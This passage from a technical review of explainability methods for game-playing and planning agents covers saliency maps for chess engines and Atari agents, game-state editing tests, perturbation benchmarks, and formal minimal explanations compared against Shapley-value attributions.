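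When they removed one random piece that the experts had left unmarked, the area under the curve was still 0.92. This shows that the scores are stable, but the paper doesn't report whether the engine still played the same move.

Removing a piece can produce an off-distribution position, although this should matter less for Stockfish 10, which searches from any legal position, than for a network trained on complete games. Puri and colleagues name three other limits. They can't remove a king, because the position would be illegal. They can't score an empty square, although an open line is often the reason for a move. And they remove only one piece at a time, so if two pieces guard the same square, removing either one may change nothing, and both get low scores. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* also moves pieces to other squares, which gives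 the king a score.

### A network that finds the move and plays another

The argument from shared tactical facts is weaker for a neural policy that plays without search. The policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero gives a probability for every legal move. Engineers normally combine it with search, but Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the network alone in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. The network solved 88.6 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. In the rest, it chose a wrong move somewhere along the winning line, so a correct list of the pieces behind the winning move can't fully explain what it did.

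Sandmann and colleagues also worked out which move the network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. In many of the failed puzzles, the network ranked the correct move first at an intermediate layer but chose a different one at the end. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles they collected, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. When the researchers altered a late layer so that the network put less weight on the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. So the network had represented the tactical facts, but a learned preference for safe play overrode them.

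SARFA could easily explain the wrong move here. Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the policy chose. A SARFA map calculated from those estimates would explain the experts' move, and would probably match their marks, even though the policy played a different move.

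Other evidence from inside chess networks is more favorable to the argument. *Chessformer* (2026) lists internal features of a network called Maia-3. One responds to a bishop or knight pinned against a rook, which is the kind of fact an expert would mention. Another is labelled "not interpretable". The labels describe when a feature is active, but they don't establish that it affects the move.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues measured effects on the move by replacing Leela's internal values for one square at a time and recording how its output changed. The square where the player would move next, after the current move and the opponent's reply, often had an outsized effect. That square may be empty, in which case neither the experts nor SARFA could have marked it. But the internal values for a square may also store information about pieces elsewhere, so a large effect does not mean that the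 action depends on what stands on that square.

### Reference sets from the rules and from play

The rules of chess can replace expert markings if the question is simple enough. Mücke and Pfahler (2022), in *Check Mate*, trained a neural classifier, rather than a policy, that sorted positions into no check, check and checkmate with 99 per cent accuracy. For each checkmate, they used a program to list the pieces whose removal would end it. In one example, several saliency maps highlighted the king and the attacking queen but gave low scores to two pawns that were essential to the mate, one guarding an escape square and the other blocking the king.

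Mücke and Pfahler suggest that the explanation methods may miss the subtler rules. Their own averages over all the checkmates in the test data help to show where the fault lies. In both columns, lower is closer to the rule-based list:

| Method | One minus correlation | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one piece at a time | 0.05 | 10.2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 | 2.8 |
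| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 14.2 |

Removing pieces gave scores that correlated at about 0.95 with the list, so the network's output did depend mainly on the pieces that the rules make essential. If that holds for the example too, the pawns' low scores were an error in the maps, and the network's reasons were sound. The high correlation is partly built in, because the list and the method are both based on what happens when a piece disappears. It still confirms that the system judges the edited boards correctly, which Puri and colleagues had to assume. Mücke and Pfahler call integrated gradients the closest method, but they measure closeness by Euclidean distance, which depends on the size of the scores as well as on which pieces score highest.

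In *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson (2024) used the agent's own play to test methods that score how much each piece matters to a neural network's estimate of who is winning. The game was Breakthrough, in which each player tries to get a piece to the far side of the board. In positions that the network rated even, the player to move won 51 per cent of games. Removing the piece that ranked highest when Pálsson masked one piece at a time reduced this to 31 per cent. Removing the piece that a gradient method ranked highest reduced it only to 49 per cent, so that piece had hardly mattered. Pálsson also checked whether the piece that went on to win the game already scored high four moves earlier, counting both players' moves. Masking one piece at a time did worst on this check, perhaps because another piece could often have won instead.

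### Attributions for recent engines

In *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, Spinnato (2025) removes pieces in many combinations and calculates Shapley values to account for pieces that back each other up. The baseline is a board with only the two kings, which is a draw. The values explain how Stockfish 17.1 rates a position, not its choice of move. If a removal makes the position illegal, Spinnato switches whose turn it is, and if the position is still illegal, counts it as a draw. The only checks are worked examples. In one, a pinned black queen gets the worst score and the bishop that pins it gets the second best, as a chess teacher would expect.

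One of Spinnato's examples bears on the argument from shared facts. Stockfish and Leela both evaluated a position from a 2018 game as better for White, but their piece scores differed considerably. Stockfish scored a white rook far higher than the black queen, while Leela scored the two similarly. Some of the gap may come from how the engines rate boards with most of the pieces missing. But if two of the strongest engines can reach the same evaluation with different piece scores, one list of marked pieces can't be the right reference for both.

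In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) use short statements about the board, such as "the player to move is ahead in material", to explain why Stockfish 18 prefers one move to another. They score each statement on positions it was not fitted to. It must be true after the better move, false after the worse one, and false in similar positions where the player has since thrown the advantage away. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the better move from the worse one but failed on the positions where the advantage was gone. They state that the score does not measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

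They also asked fifteen titled players which of two explanations better explained why one position was superior to another. When two of these players judged the same pair, they agreed 63 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Marking the pieces in a puzzle with a single solution is easier, so the three experts who marked SARFA's puzzles may have agreed far more often. Puri and colleagues report only the majority vote, so readers can't tell how many of the marks were decided two to one.

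## Atari agents tested by editing the game state

Saliency methods for Atari agents mostly blur or mask part of the screen rather than change something a player can name, yet people describe the resulting maps in terms of enemies, tunnels and targets. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) argues for testing these descriptions by editing the game itself and checking whether the saliency map changes as the description implies.

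### Changing pixels and changing the game

An Atari game keeps a hidden state, such as the position of each object and the current score, and draws every frame from it. The agent's network receives only the frames. A saliency method alters a frame after the game has drawn it, which can produce a picture the game would never draw. Even if the network's response to that picture is sensible, it shows only the effect of changing pixels, and several concepts can share the same pixels. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a gap in the bricks is both a route to the ceiling and a sign that more points are coming.

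Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same | Adding noise too faint for people to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Changes | Stays the same | Mirroring the scene |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Changes | Moving the player to a new position |

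"Fat-hand" is a term from causal modelling for a change meant to alter one thing that also alters others. The same edit can belong to different rows for different concepts. For example, sliding the bricks sideways in Breakout preserves "there is a tunnel" but may change "the tunnel is above the paddle".

Atrey and colleagues also propose a template for stating claims so that an experiment could prove them wrong:

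$$\text{concepts } X \text{ are salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ resulting in behaviour } B$$

Here $R$ is something the network has learned to represent. In the best-known claim about Breakout, $X$ is the bricks, $R$ is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and $B$ is moving the paddle to send the ball towards that tunnel.

Few published claims had undergone such a test. Atrey and colleagues looked at 90 papers that cited one of four types of saliency map and found that 11 used the maps to make a total of 46 claims about agents. The papers treated a highlighted area as the agent's focus in every claim, and also explained the agent's behaviour in 40 of them. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Two of these were from Annasamy and Sycara, who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route. They placed an extra pellet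 beside the route, but the agent did not eat it and kept making the moves it had made in training.

Some of the other claims were hard to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see how to disprove that. A researcher could test a narrower version by replacing the diver with an enemy in the same place and checking whether the agent still fires.

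### The Breakout tunnel

Atrey and colleagues edited the games using *ToyBox* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018), a set of rewritten Atari games that lets a researcher pause play, change the game state and resume. Atrey and colleagues trained one agent per game and made saliency maps in three ways: taking gradients, blurring patches and masking whole objects.

Atrey and colleagues edited a Breakout frame in which the saliency map strongly highlighted a tunnel on one side. Saliency on the tunnel faded when they moved the bricks left and grew when they moved them right. Mirroring the bricks did not produce a mirrored map, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle. They concluded that the saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's position, so the tunnel's presence alone could not explain the highlight.

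Mirroring everything is the most informative of these edits because it keeps the tunnel in the same position relative to the ball and paddle. But the conclusion depends on Atrey and colleagues' explicit assumption that, if the agent has learned a concept, the link between that concept and the saliency should remain after the edit. This may not hold, because only the early layers of a typical Atari network apply the same filters everywhere on the screen. The later layers have separate weights for each position, and training adjusts those weights most for the positions that come up most often.

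Suppose an agent aims at the tunnel whenever the following margin is positive, where $t_R$ is 1 if there is a tunnel on the right and $t_L$ is 1 if there is one on the left:

$$m = 3\,t_R + 0.5\,t_L - 0.4$$

The margin is 2.6 with a tunnel on the right, 0.1 with one on the left, and −0.4 with none. The agent aims at the tunnel on either side and would not aim there without it, so the tunnel is necessary in both cases. Yet masking the tunnel lowers the margin by 3 on the right and by only 0.5 on the left, so the agent's saliency maps would fail the mirror test even though it has learned to aim at tunnels on both sides.

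Watching where the ball goes avoids this problem. Foley and colleagues, a team that included Clary and Jensen, had already done so with two agents of their own. For each brick, they removed all the other bricks in its column, leaving a tunnel that needed one more hit, and timed how long the agent took to finish it. Median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps, whereas an agent that exploited tunnels should have been quick everywhere. Each agent sent the ball to the same places whatever the board looked like. The agent with 10 million steps of training favoured the right side, and the one with 50 million favoured the centre column. The second agent played well, averaging 777 points out of a possible 864. In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) repeated the test and again found one central column that the agent cleared much faster than most others.

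These results are better evidence against the tunnel claim than the mirrored maps are. But they come from different agents trained with a different algorithm, so they do not show that the highlighted tunnel was irrelevant to the agent Atrey and colleagues studied. That agent's network also estimates future reward when it chooses an action, and the tunnel might have mattered to that estimate. A nearly open tunnel is a good reason to expect points, even for an agent that never aims at it.

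### The displayed score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player moves through a maze and avoids five enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which surprised Atrey and colleagues because a person would not need the score to decide where to go. They suggested that the agent might use the score to guide its route. The game is deterministic, so an agent that follows the same path each time will reach the same places with the same scores.

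They edited the displayed score in four ways, ran 50 games for each over 1,000 time steps, and recorded both the reward and the saliency on the score. All four edits lowered the total reward by different amounts, usually because the agent died earlier, but the saliency hardly changed. The table gives the correlation over time between each edit's effect on the reward and its effect on the saliency.

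| Edit to the displayed score | Object masking | Blurring | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not reported |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| One fixed number for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and counts down | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Atrey and colleagues' results list three of the four object-masking correlations as statistically significant, although their text describes all but one as insignificant. Significance means little here, since the calculation treats 1,000 successive moments of play as independent. The correlations are weak in any case, and even the largest, 0.274, accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation. Part of that correlation may come from how they handled early deaths. After a death they set the saliency to zero and froze the reward, so both would fall below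 their values in the unedited game at the same time.

This result is more favourable to the maps than it first appears on the test of whether determining concepts receive high saliency. The maps correctly marked the displayed score as important, since changing it changed how well the agent played. But as with the opponent's paddle in Pong, they could not show what the agent used the score for, or which false scores would harm its play most.

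One weakness of the experiment is that ToyBox can create situations that never occur in normal play, such as a score of 0 above a half-finished maze. A network might play badly there because it relied on the score to find its way, or because the combination was new to it. Swapping in scores from other games at a similar stage would help separate these explanations.

### Enemies near and far

From the maps, Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies were more salient when close to the player, which would suggest that the agent had learned to recognise and avoid nearby enemies. They checked this impression in 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies closer or farther away and measured the saliency again.

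With object masking, the correlation between distance and saliency in ordinary play ranged from −0.275 to 0.119 across the different enemies. This range excludes one coefficient that is probably a misprint because it doesn't fit its p-value. With blurring, all five enemies had higher saliency when they were closer, but distance explained at most about 10 per cent of the variation. When the researchers moved the enemies, the relationship mostly disappeared, with correlations between −0.063 and 0.039 for object masking and between −0.126 and 0.132 for blurring. The published p-values imply only about 110 to 150 edited frames for each of four enemies, which is enough to rule out a strong effect of distance but not a weak one.

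Distance is a poor measure of danger, so we can't safely conclude that the agent ignored its enemies. Atrey and colleagues added up the horizontal and vertical gaps between the player and the enemy, which takes no account of the maze or the enemy's direction. An enemy two passages away and approaching may matter more than a closer one that is moving away.

The agent may also have had little need to watch the enemies. Tosch and colleagues concluded from observing the original game that Amidar's enemies move in fixed loops, probably stored in a table. An agent could therefore learn a safe route by timing alone, using the displayed score as a clock. This would explain both the salient score and the weak effect of distance, though nobody has tested it on this agent. A test would need enemies that behave differently, such as those in the versions of Amidar that Tosch and colleagues built, where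 enemies turn at random or chase the player. If an enemy follows a stored loop, moving it has no lasting effect, because it jumps back to the next position in the table.

### Recording actions instead of maps

Atrey and colleagues recommend treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses rather than as explanations. Their experiments support this advice for claims about what an agent has learned. They provide less evidence about whether the maps are faithful, because two of the three studies compare one saliency map with another without recording whether the action changed. The third study, on the displayed score, measures behaviour, but as the reward over a whole game.

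Game edits could supply a reference set for individual actions. Let $E_c$ be a collection of edits that change concept $c$ and as little else as possible. For a state $s$, the share of edits that change the action is

$$F_c(s) = \frac{1}{|E_c|}\sum_{e\in E_c} \mathbf{1}\big[\pi(e(s)) \neq \pi(s)\big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the edit changes the action and 0 otherwise. A concept with $F_c(s)$ above zero is necessary within the range of those edits. In the tunnel example, removing the tunnel changes the action on either side of the screen, so the tunnel belongs in both reference sets despite the sixfold difference in saliency. The calculation needs only one pass through the network per edit. It is harder for agents with memory, because an edited frame may contradict what the network has stored from earlier frames. Atrey and colleagues warn against repeated edits for such agents.

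Testing concepts that matter only in combination requires editing two things at once. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) sets up such a test in Crafter, a survival game in which an agent can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe. The researchers add or remove objects in the world and the agent's inventory while keeping the network's weights fixed. If the network has learned the rule, adding a diamond should raise its estimate of future reward much more when the agent has the pickaxe. A network that merely associates diamonds with reward would raise its estimate either way. The test covers the network's value estimate but not the agent's choice of action.

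### A benchmark of perturbation maps

Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, raised another objection to Atrey and colleagues' approach, that a hypothesis based on a saliency map may fail either because the map was wrong or because the person misread it. They also pointed out that forming and checking hypotheses by hand takes a lot of work, and they wanted automatic measures of the maps themselves, which were rare for game-playing agents. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes such maps as mainly an exploratory tool.

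Huber and colleagues trained agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Space Invaders and Frostbite, and compared five ways of making saliency maps on 1,000 states from each game. Two were the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues and SARFA, the method from the chess study. The other three were occlusion, which covers small patches of the screen with a single colour; RISE, which covers many random parts of the screen at once and averages the results; and LIME, which fits a simple model to the effect of deleting groups of similar pixels.

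In one check, Huber and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer. A map that reflects what the network learned should then change a great deal. Most maps did, but the blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized, even though that layer affects the action most directly. The cause was the scoring formula, which adds up the changes in all the actions' values. When they scored only the change in the chosen action's value, the maps depended much more on the output layer. Using black patches instead of blur made little difference.

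The other check was a version of the test that adds the highest-scoring pixels first. It starts with a frame of black pixels or random noise and restores about 1 per cent of the pixels at a time. If the output rises quickly, the area under its curve is large and the map scores well.

These agents estimate a value $q(I,a)$ for each action $a$ in frame $I$, and that number combines how good the situation is with how good the action is. Huber and colleagues therefore also measured the action's advantage over the average of the available actions $\mathcal{A}$:

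$$A(I,a) = q(I,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'\in\mathcal{A}} q(I,a')$$

Hiding the displayed score might lower every action's value by the same amount, as removing White's queen did in the chess example. A map based on values would then highlight the score, while one based on the advantage would not.

These are the average results for Ms. Pac-Man. Higher is better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

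| Map | Value, black start | Value, noise start | Advantage, black start | Advantage, noise start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
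| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

No map did well in every column. Occlusion with black did best for value on frames that started black, but worse than a random map on frames that started as noise. Changing the patches to grey reversed this. SARFA was best at identifying pixels that affected the advantage, provided that its way of hiding pixels suited the starting frame. Results varied widely around the averages (the 3.08 has a standard deviation of 3.2), and the pattern was different in Breakout, where LIME did best on most measures.

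Huber and colleagues also tried 4,918 combinations of settings and chose among them using the same measure, so each method had a fair chance to do well. They conclude that none of the methods can identify the most relevant region in general. A researcher has to decide whether to explain the agent's choice or its estimate of the situation, and what counts as hiding an object. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a black patch effectively deletes an object because the background is black.

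Most of the methods often highlighted the displayed score in Ms. Pac-Man, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected did. They consider SARFA's result sensible because a player doesn't need the score to choose a move. But that argument is about what the task requires, and in Amidar changing the score did affect play, so leaving the score out of a map is not in itself a sign of faithfulness.

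### An emulator with known workings

Maier, Bayer and Krauss addressed the lack of a reliable reference by reconstructing the console itself. Their June 2026 paper, *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, presents two reconstructions of the Atari 2600, including its processor, memory and graphics chip. On all 64 games they tested, both versions matched an established emulator in every byte of the console's main memory and every pixel of every frame.

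The reconstructions also allow gradients, which an ordinary console does not. Its logic moves in whole steps, so most slopes are zero or undefined. Maier and colleagues pair each exact value with a smooth approximation:

$$\text{output} = \text{smooth} + \text{sg}(\text{exact} - \text{smooth})$$

The function $\text{sg}$ makes the gradient calculation treat the bracket as a constant. The smooth terms cancel in the output, so its value is exact, but its slope is that of the smooth version, which substitutes for the slope the real machine lacks.

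They tried this on one scene from Space Invaders by asking how the joystick affects the screen. The ordinary gradient was zero everywhere because the joystick affects the screen through the cannon's position, which is a whole number. When they replaced that step with one that spreads the cannon smoothly between neighbouring positions, the whole gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. Working backwards from the cannon's movement gave +35.7 for "right", −35.7 for "left" and 0 for "up" and "down". The known wiring confirms these directions and proves that the joystick does affect the screen, even though the ordinary gradient was zero.

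The exact match on 64 games fully explains the console and the game's mechanism, but a network trained to play on it remains as opaque as before. Maier and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not study a trained agent or rank attribution methods.

The emulator could still connect pixel scores to concepts. If $c$ is a quantity in the game, such as the cannon's position, and $x_i$ are the pixels, the chain rule gives its effect on the agent's output $f$:

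$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial c} = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial c}$$

The emulator supplies the second factor, or a substitute for it. The first factor is the network's plain gradient, which can be zero for a pixel that matters and large for one that never changes. Editing the memory directly may be more useful. With the reconstructed console, a researcher can change one byte in the original game, know exactly which pixels change, and record whether the agent acts differently. ToyBox, by contrast, is a rewritten imitation of the games, and its makers had to infer details such as the enemies' loops by watching.

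## A planning network and the smallest set of conditions that fixes its action

Editing a game tests only the changes a researcher thinks of. If a network is small enough, a solver can instead search all possible states and prove that certain conditions fix the action. Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux (2023), in *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, extend this approach from single decisions to whole plans. In their running example, Yvette must take a toll road to reach her holiday destination. She can pay cash at the gate or buy a weekly pass online, but she starts with neither cash nor a pass. The policy sends her to a cash machine, then to the toll gate, then to her destination.

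A correct explanation of her detour must include that her destination is on the other side of the toll road, that she has no pass, and that she has no cash. The destination alone doesn't account for the detour. The last two conditions are absences, so if a network received "has a pass" and "has cash" as inputs, both would be informative zeros, which gradient times input would miss.

### Finding a minimal explanation

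A state gives every variable a value, and a partial state $z$ gives values to only some of them. Selvey and colleagues call $z$ an explanation of a sequence of $n$ actions if the policy produces that sequence from every state that agrees with $z$:

$$\text{for every } s \in S:\quad z \subseteq s \;\Rightarrow\; \pi^n(s) = (a_1,\dots,a_n)$$

The explanation is minimal if dropping any condition would break this guarantee. Another minimal explanation of the same plan may have fewer conditions. Since a minimal explanation needs every condition it contains, an odd condition is a reason to suspect the policy.

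The algorithm finds one minimal explanation:

1. Run the policy and record its actions. Start with an explanation that contains every condition in the initial state.
2. Drop one condition. Ask the solver whether any state that fits the remaining conditions would lead to a different first action.
3. If not, update the remaining conditions with the effects of the first action and check the second action in the same way, and so on. Stop early if an action overwrites the dropped variable, because its initial value no longer matters.
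4. If the solver finds a different action at any step, put the condition back. Otherwise, leave it out.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other conditions.

One pass is enough, because a condition that is necessary when the algorithm tests it remains necessary after the algorithm removes others. For $m$ variables and $n$ actions, the algorithm calls the solver at most $n \times m$ times. Each call involves one copy of the network, whereas checking the whole plan in a single call would require $n$ copies.

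Selvey and colleagues illustrate this with a toy policy of four rules. When Yvette reaches the cash machine, she withdraws cash if it is sunny and buys a pass online if it is not. The algorithm permanently removes the condition "it is Friday". When it removes "it is sunny", her first action is still to drive to the cash machine, but on a rainy day her second would be to buy a pass, so the algorithm restores the condition. The restored condition reveals a flaw in the policy, since driving to a cash machine is pointless if she then buys the pass online. An explanation of the first action alone would not reveal this flaw, because the policy sends her to the machine in any weather.

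### Results on trained networks

The trained policies were Action Schema Networks, neural networks designed for planning. Selvey and colleagues translated each policy into equations and yes-or-no variables that a commercial solver could handle, and tested the algorithm on four kinds of problem.

| Domain | Task | Problems | Solved by the policy | Explained within the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
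| Blocksworld | Restack 2 to 10 blocks | 90 | 71% | All those solved |
| Gripper | Carry 1 to 15 balls between two rooms | 15 | 100% | 93% |
| n-Puzzle | Slide tiles on a 2 by 2 grid | 11 | 100% | All |
| Parking | Rearrange two cars among 2 to 4 kerbs | 22 | 55% | All those solved |

The time limit was three hours per problem, or four for Gripper. Such a proof depends on the solver's arithmetic, and the reported sizes and times exclude ten problems on which the solver was numerically unstable.

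Every explanation was smaller than the network's input. Most Gripper explanations contained a quarter of the input, the locations of the robot and the balls. The algorithm was 5 to 10 times faster than checking whole plans at once, but explaining a 41-step plan for 14 balls still took 1,442 solver calls.

These experiments show that minimal explanations can be short and that a computer can find them for small networks. They include no case where an irrelevant condition exposed a flaw in a trained network, since the weather example comes from the toy policy. Selvey and colleagues also did not compare the explanations with attribution scores.

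### Relevant and necessary features

An action can have several minimal sufficient sets. If Yvette had both a pass and cash, either would be enough for the policy to send her straight to the toll gate. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and irrelevant otherwise. A companion paper, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023), calls a feature necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set.

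This agrees with the earlier definition of a necessary concept, as long as both use the same range of states. If changing feature $i$ alone can never change the action, the other features are sufficient together, so they contain a minimal sufficient set that leaves $i$ out. Conversely, if some minimal sufficient set leaves $i$ out, changing $i$ alone cannot change the action.

In the earlier door example, the minimal sufficient sets are {key, door in view} and {key, no enemy near}. "Door in view" and "no enemy near" are each in only one set, so they are relevant but not necessary, and the test does not cover them. The day of the week is in neither set, so it should score low. If Yvette has both a pass and cash, neither is necessary, so the first half of the test does not apply to them.

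### A necessary feature with a score of zero

Shapley values can fail both halves of the test. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The input to explain is $(1,1)$. As long as $x_1$ is 1, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is, so $x_1$ is necessary and $x_2$ is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. It is 1 with $x_1$ fixed, 1.25 with $x_2$ fixed and 1 with both fixed. The Shapley values are therefore

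$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0.75) + \tfrac12(1-1.25) = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1.25-0.75) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.25$$

The necessary feature, $x_1$, scores zero because fixing it raises one average and lowers the other by the same amount. The irrelevant feature, $x_2$, gets a positive score because the averages include inputs where $x_1$ is 0, and $x_2$ matters for those inputs. The much simpler method of switching one feature at a time to its other value passes the test here, giving −0.5 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

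To find out how common such failures are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features at all 16 inputs. Their main percentages give the share of functions that have the problem for at least one input. Dividing their counts by the total number of function-input pairs gives much lower percentages.

| Problem | Share of functions | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
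| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.90% | 0.16% |

Most of these functions look nothing like a trained model, so Huang and Marques-Silva also examined two published decision trees. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 19.7 per cent of inputs to a tree that diagnoses meningitis and 16.8 per cent of inputs to one that judges whether fruit is ripe.

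These rates overstate how often the scores fail the first half of the test, because a relevant feature need not be necessary. For one patient in the meningitis tree, the minimal sufficient sets are {age, zone of residence} and {age, vomiting}. Age is the only necessary feature and ranks first with a score of 0.36, so the scores pass the first half of the test. They fail the second half because the absence of petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin) is irrelevant but ranks second in absolute value at −0.14, ahead of zone and vomiting at 0.04 each.

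### Objections and repairs

Huang and Marques-Silva address the objection, among others, that other versions of Shapley values, such as those with a single baseline, might behave better. They reply that baselines did even worse in their first experiments. In the two-feature example, the result depends on the baseline. With $(0,0)$, the irrelevant feature scores 1 and the necessary one 0.5, but with $(0,1)$ the scores are 0 and −0.5, which pass the test.

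Another objection is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that they can't imagine a meaning for a Shapley value that wouldn't mislead people when an irrelevant feature ranks first. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who developed this use of Shapley values and claimed in 2010 that a feature with "no influence" scores zero.

The objection is stronger than they acknowledge. That guarantee covers only features that never affect the output, and $x_2$ does affect it when $x_1$ is 0. The score of 0.25 correctly measures how knowing $x_2$ shifts the average prediction. But it doesn't show what determined the output at $(1,1)$, so the counterexample still matters for anyone who uses Shapley values to find determining concepts.

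Since then, the same group has tried to repair the scores. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes new ways to value a set of features, and a simple change to the SHAP software that corrects some of the faults. *The Explanation Game* (2025) keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the average output with a yes-or-no value:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

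In the two-feature example, $x_1$ now scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. In the door example, the repaired scores equal the Shapley values with an all-zero baseline. Irrelevant features always score zero, and relevant ones always score above zero. However, the repaired scores do not reflect partial influence, because a set that preserves the action in 99 per cent of states gets the same low value as one that preserves it in 10 per cent.

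Létoffé and colleagues used a tool called nuSHAP to calculate the repaired scores, then compared them with SHAP scores on 11 datasets. They measured how well the two rankings of the top five features agreed, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers, 0.37 on one about income and 0 on images of handwritten digits. They describe the results as showing essentially no correlation, which fits the larger datasets but not the flowers.

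Low overlap does not show which ranking is right. For complex models, nuSHAP checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, so a "sufficient" set is one with no counterexample in that sample. If no other record in the sample shares a value with the input, all features get the same score, as they do with conditional Shapley values calculated from matching records.

### How often the top features are necessary or sufficient

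Mothilal and colleagues had already tested two common attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, for necessity and sufficiency in 2020, using trained classifiers instead of small examples. They took 200 random inputs from each of three datasets on income and credit, ranked the features with each method, and used two programs to search for altered inputs that changed the prediction. They tested necessity by letting the programs change only one top-ranked feature, and sufficiency by holding that feature fixed and letting the programs change everything else.

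In the German credit data, which have 20 features, the necessity of each of the top three features was at most 50 per cent and often below 30 per cent. Sufficiency was close to zero for the German credit and income data. A lender's own loan grade dominated the third dataset, and changing it was almost always enough to flip the prediction. But the grade's sufficiency was below 20 per cent with the program that looked for varied alternatives.

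These low figures don't prove the rankings wrong. A prediction may have no necessary feature, and a single feature is rarely sufficient, as the key in the door example illustrates. The measure of necessity is also strict, because it divides the number of different altered inputs the program finds by the number requested. A yes-or-no feature has only one alternative value, so if the researchers request eight altered inputs, its necessity can't exceed 12.5 per cent.

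The order of the features is more informative. Higher-ranked features were generally more necessary, except for the feature that LIME ranked second in the income data. Rank matched necessity less reliably in a hospital dataset with over 200 features, where changing LIME's third-ranked feature flipped the prediction more often than changing its first.

More recently, *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) applied a similar test to models for prospect risking, or estimating the chance that a drilling site holds oil or gas. A feature that LIME or SHAP ranked above others sometimes did not rank above them in necessity or sufficiency. None of these models is a policy, and neither study measured the scores of the necessary features when there were any.

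### Values that never occur

A solver that checks every conceivable state will also check impossible ones. In the earlier worked example, the key's velocity $v$ is always zero, but the solver would still list it as necessary because of a weight that training never adjusted. The solver's logic is correct, and the error comes from including states that can't occur.

The remedy is to give the solver the known constraints, written $K$, and have it search only the states that satisfy them:

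$$\text{for every } s \text{ that satisfies } K:\quad z \subseteq s \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s) = a$$

If $K$ includes $v=0$, dropping the velocity from an explanation can never produce a counterexample, so no minimal explanation contains it. The key's offset $k$ and "has the key" ($h$) both remain necessary. Including $v=0$ in $K$ therefore removes the always-zero feature but keeps the informative zero, whereas multiplying by the input removes both.

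Selvey and colleagues used no such background knowledge, but they expect it to simplify explanations greatly. They cite a proof by Yu and colleagues that the one-pass search still finds a minimal explanation of a single decision when it includes constraints. For a whole plan, the slow method that checks all the steps together also finds a minimal explanation with constraints, but the faster algorithm may leave in unnecessary conditions.

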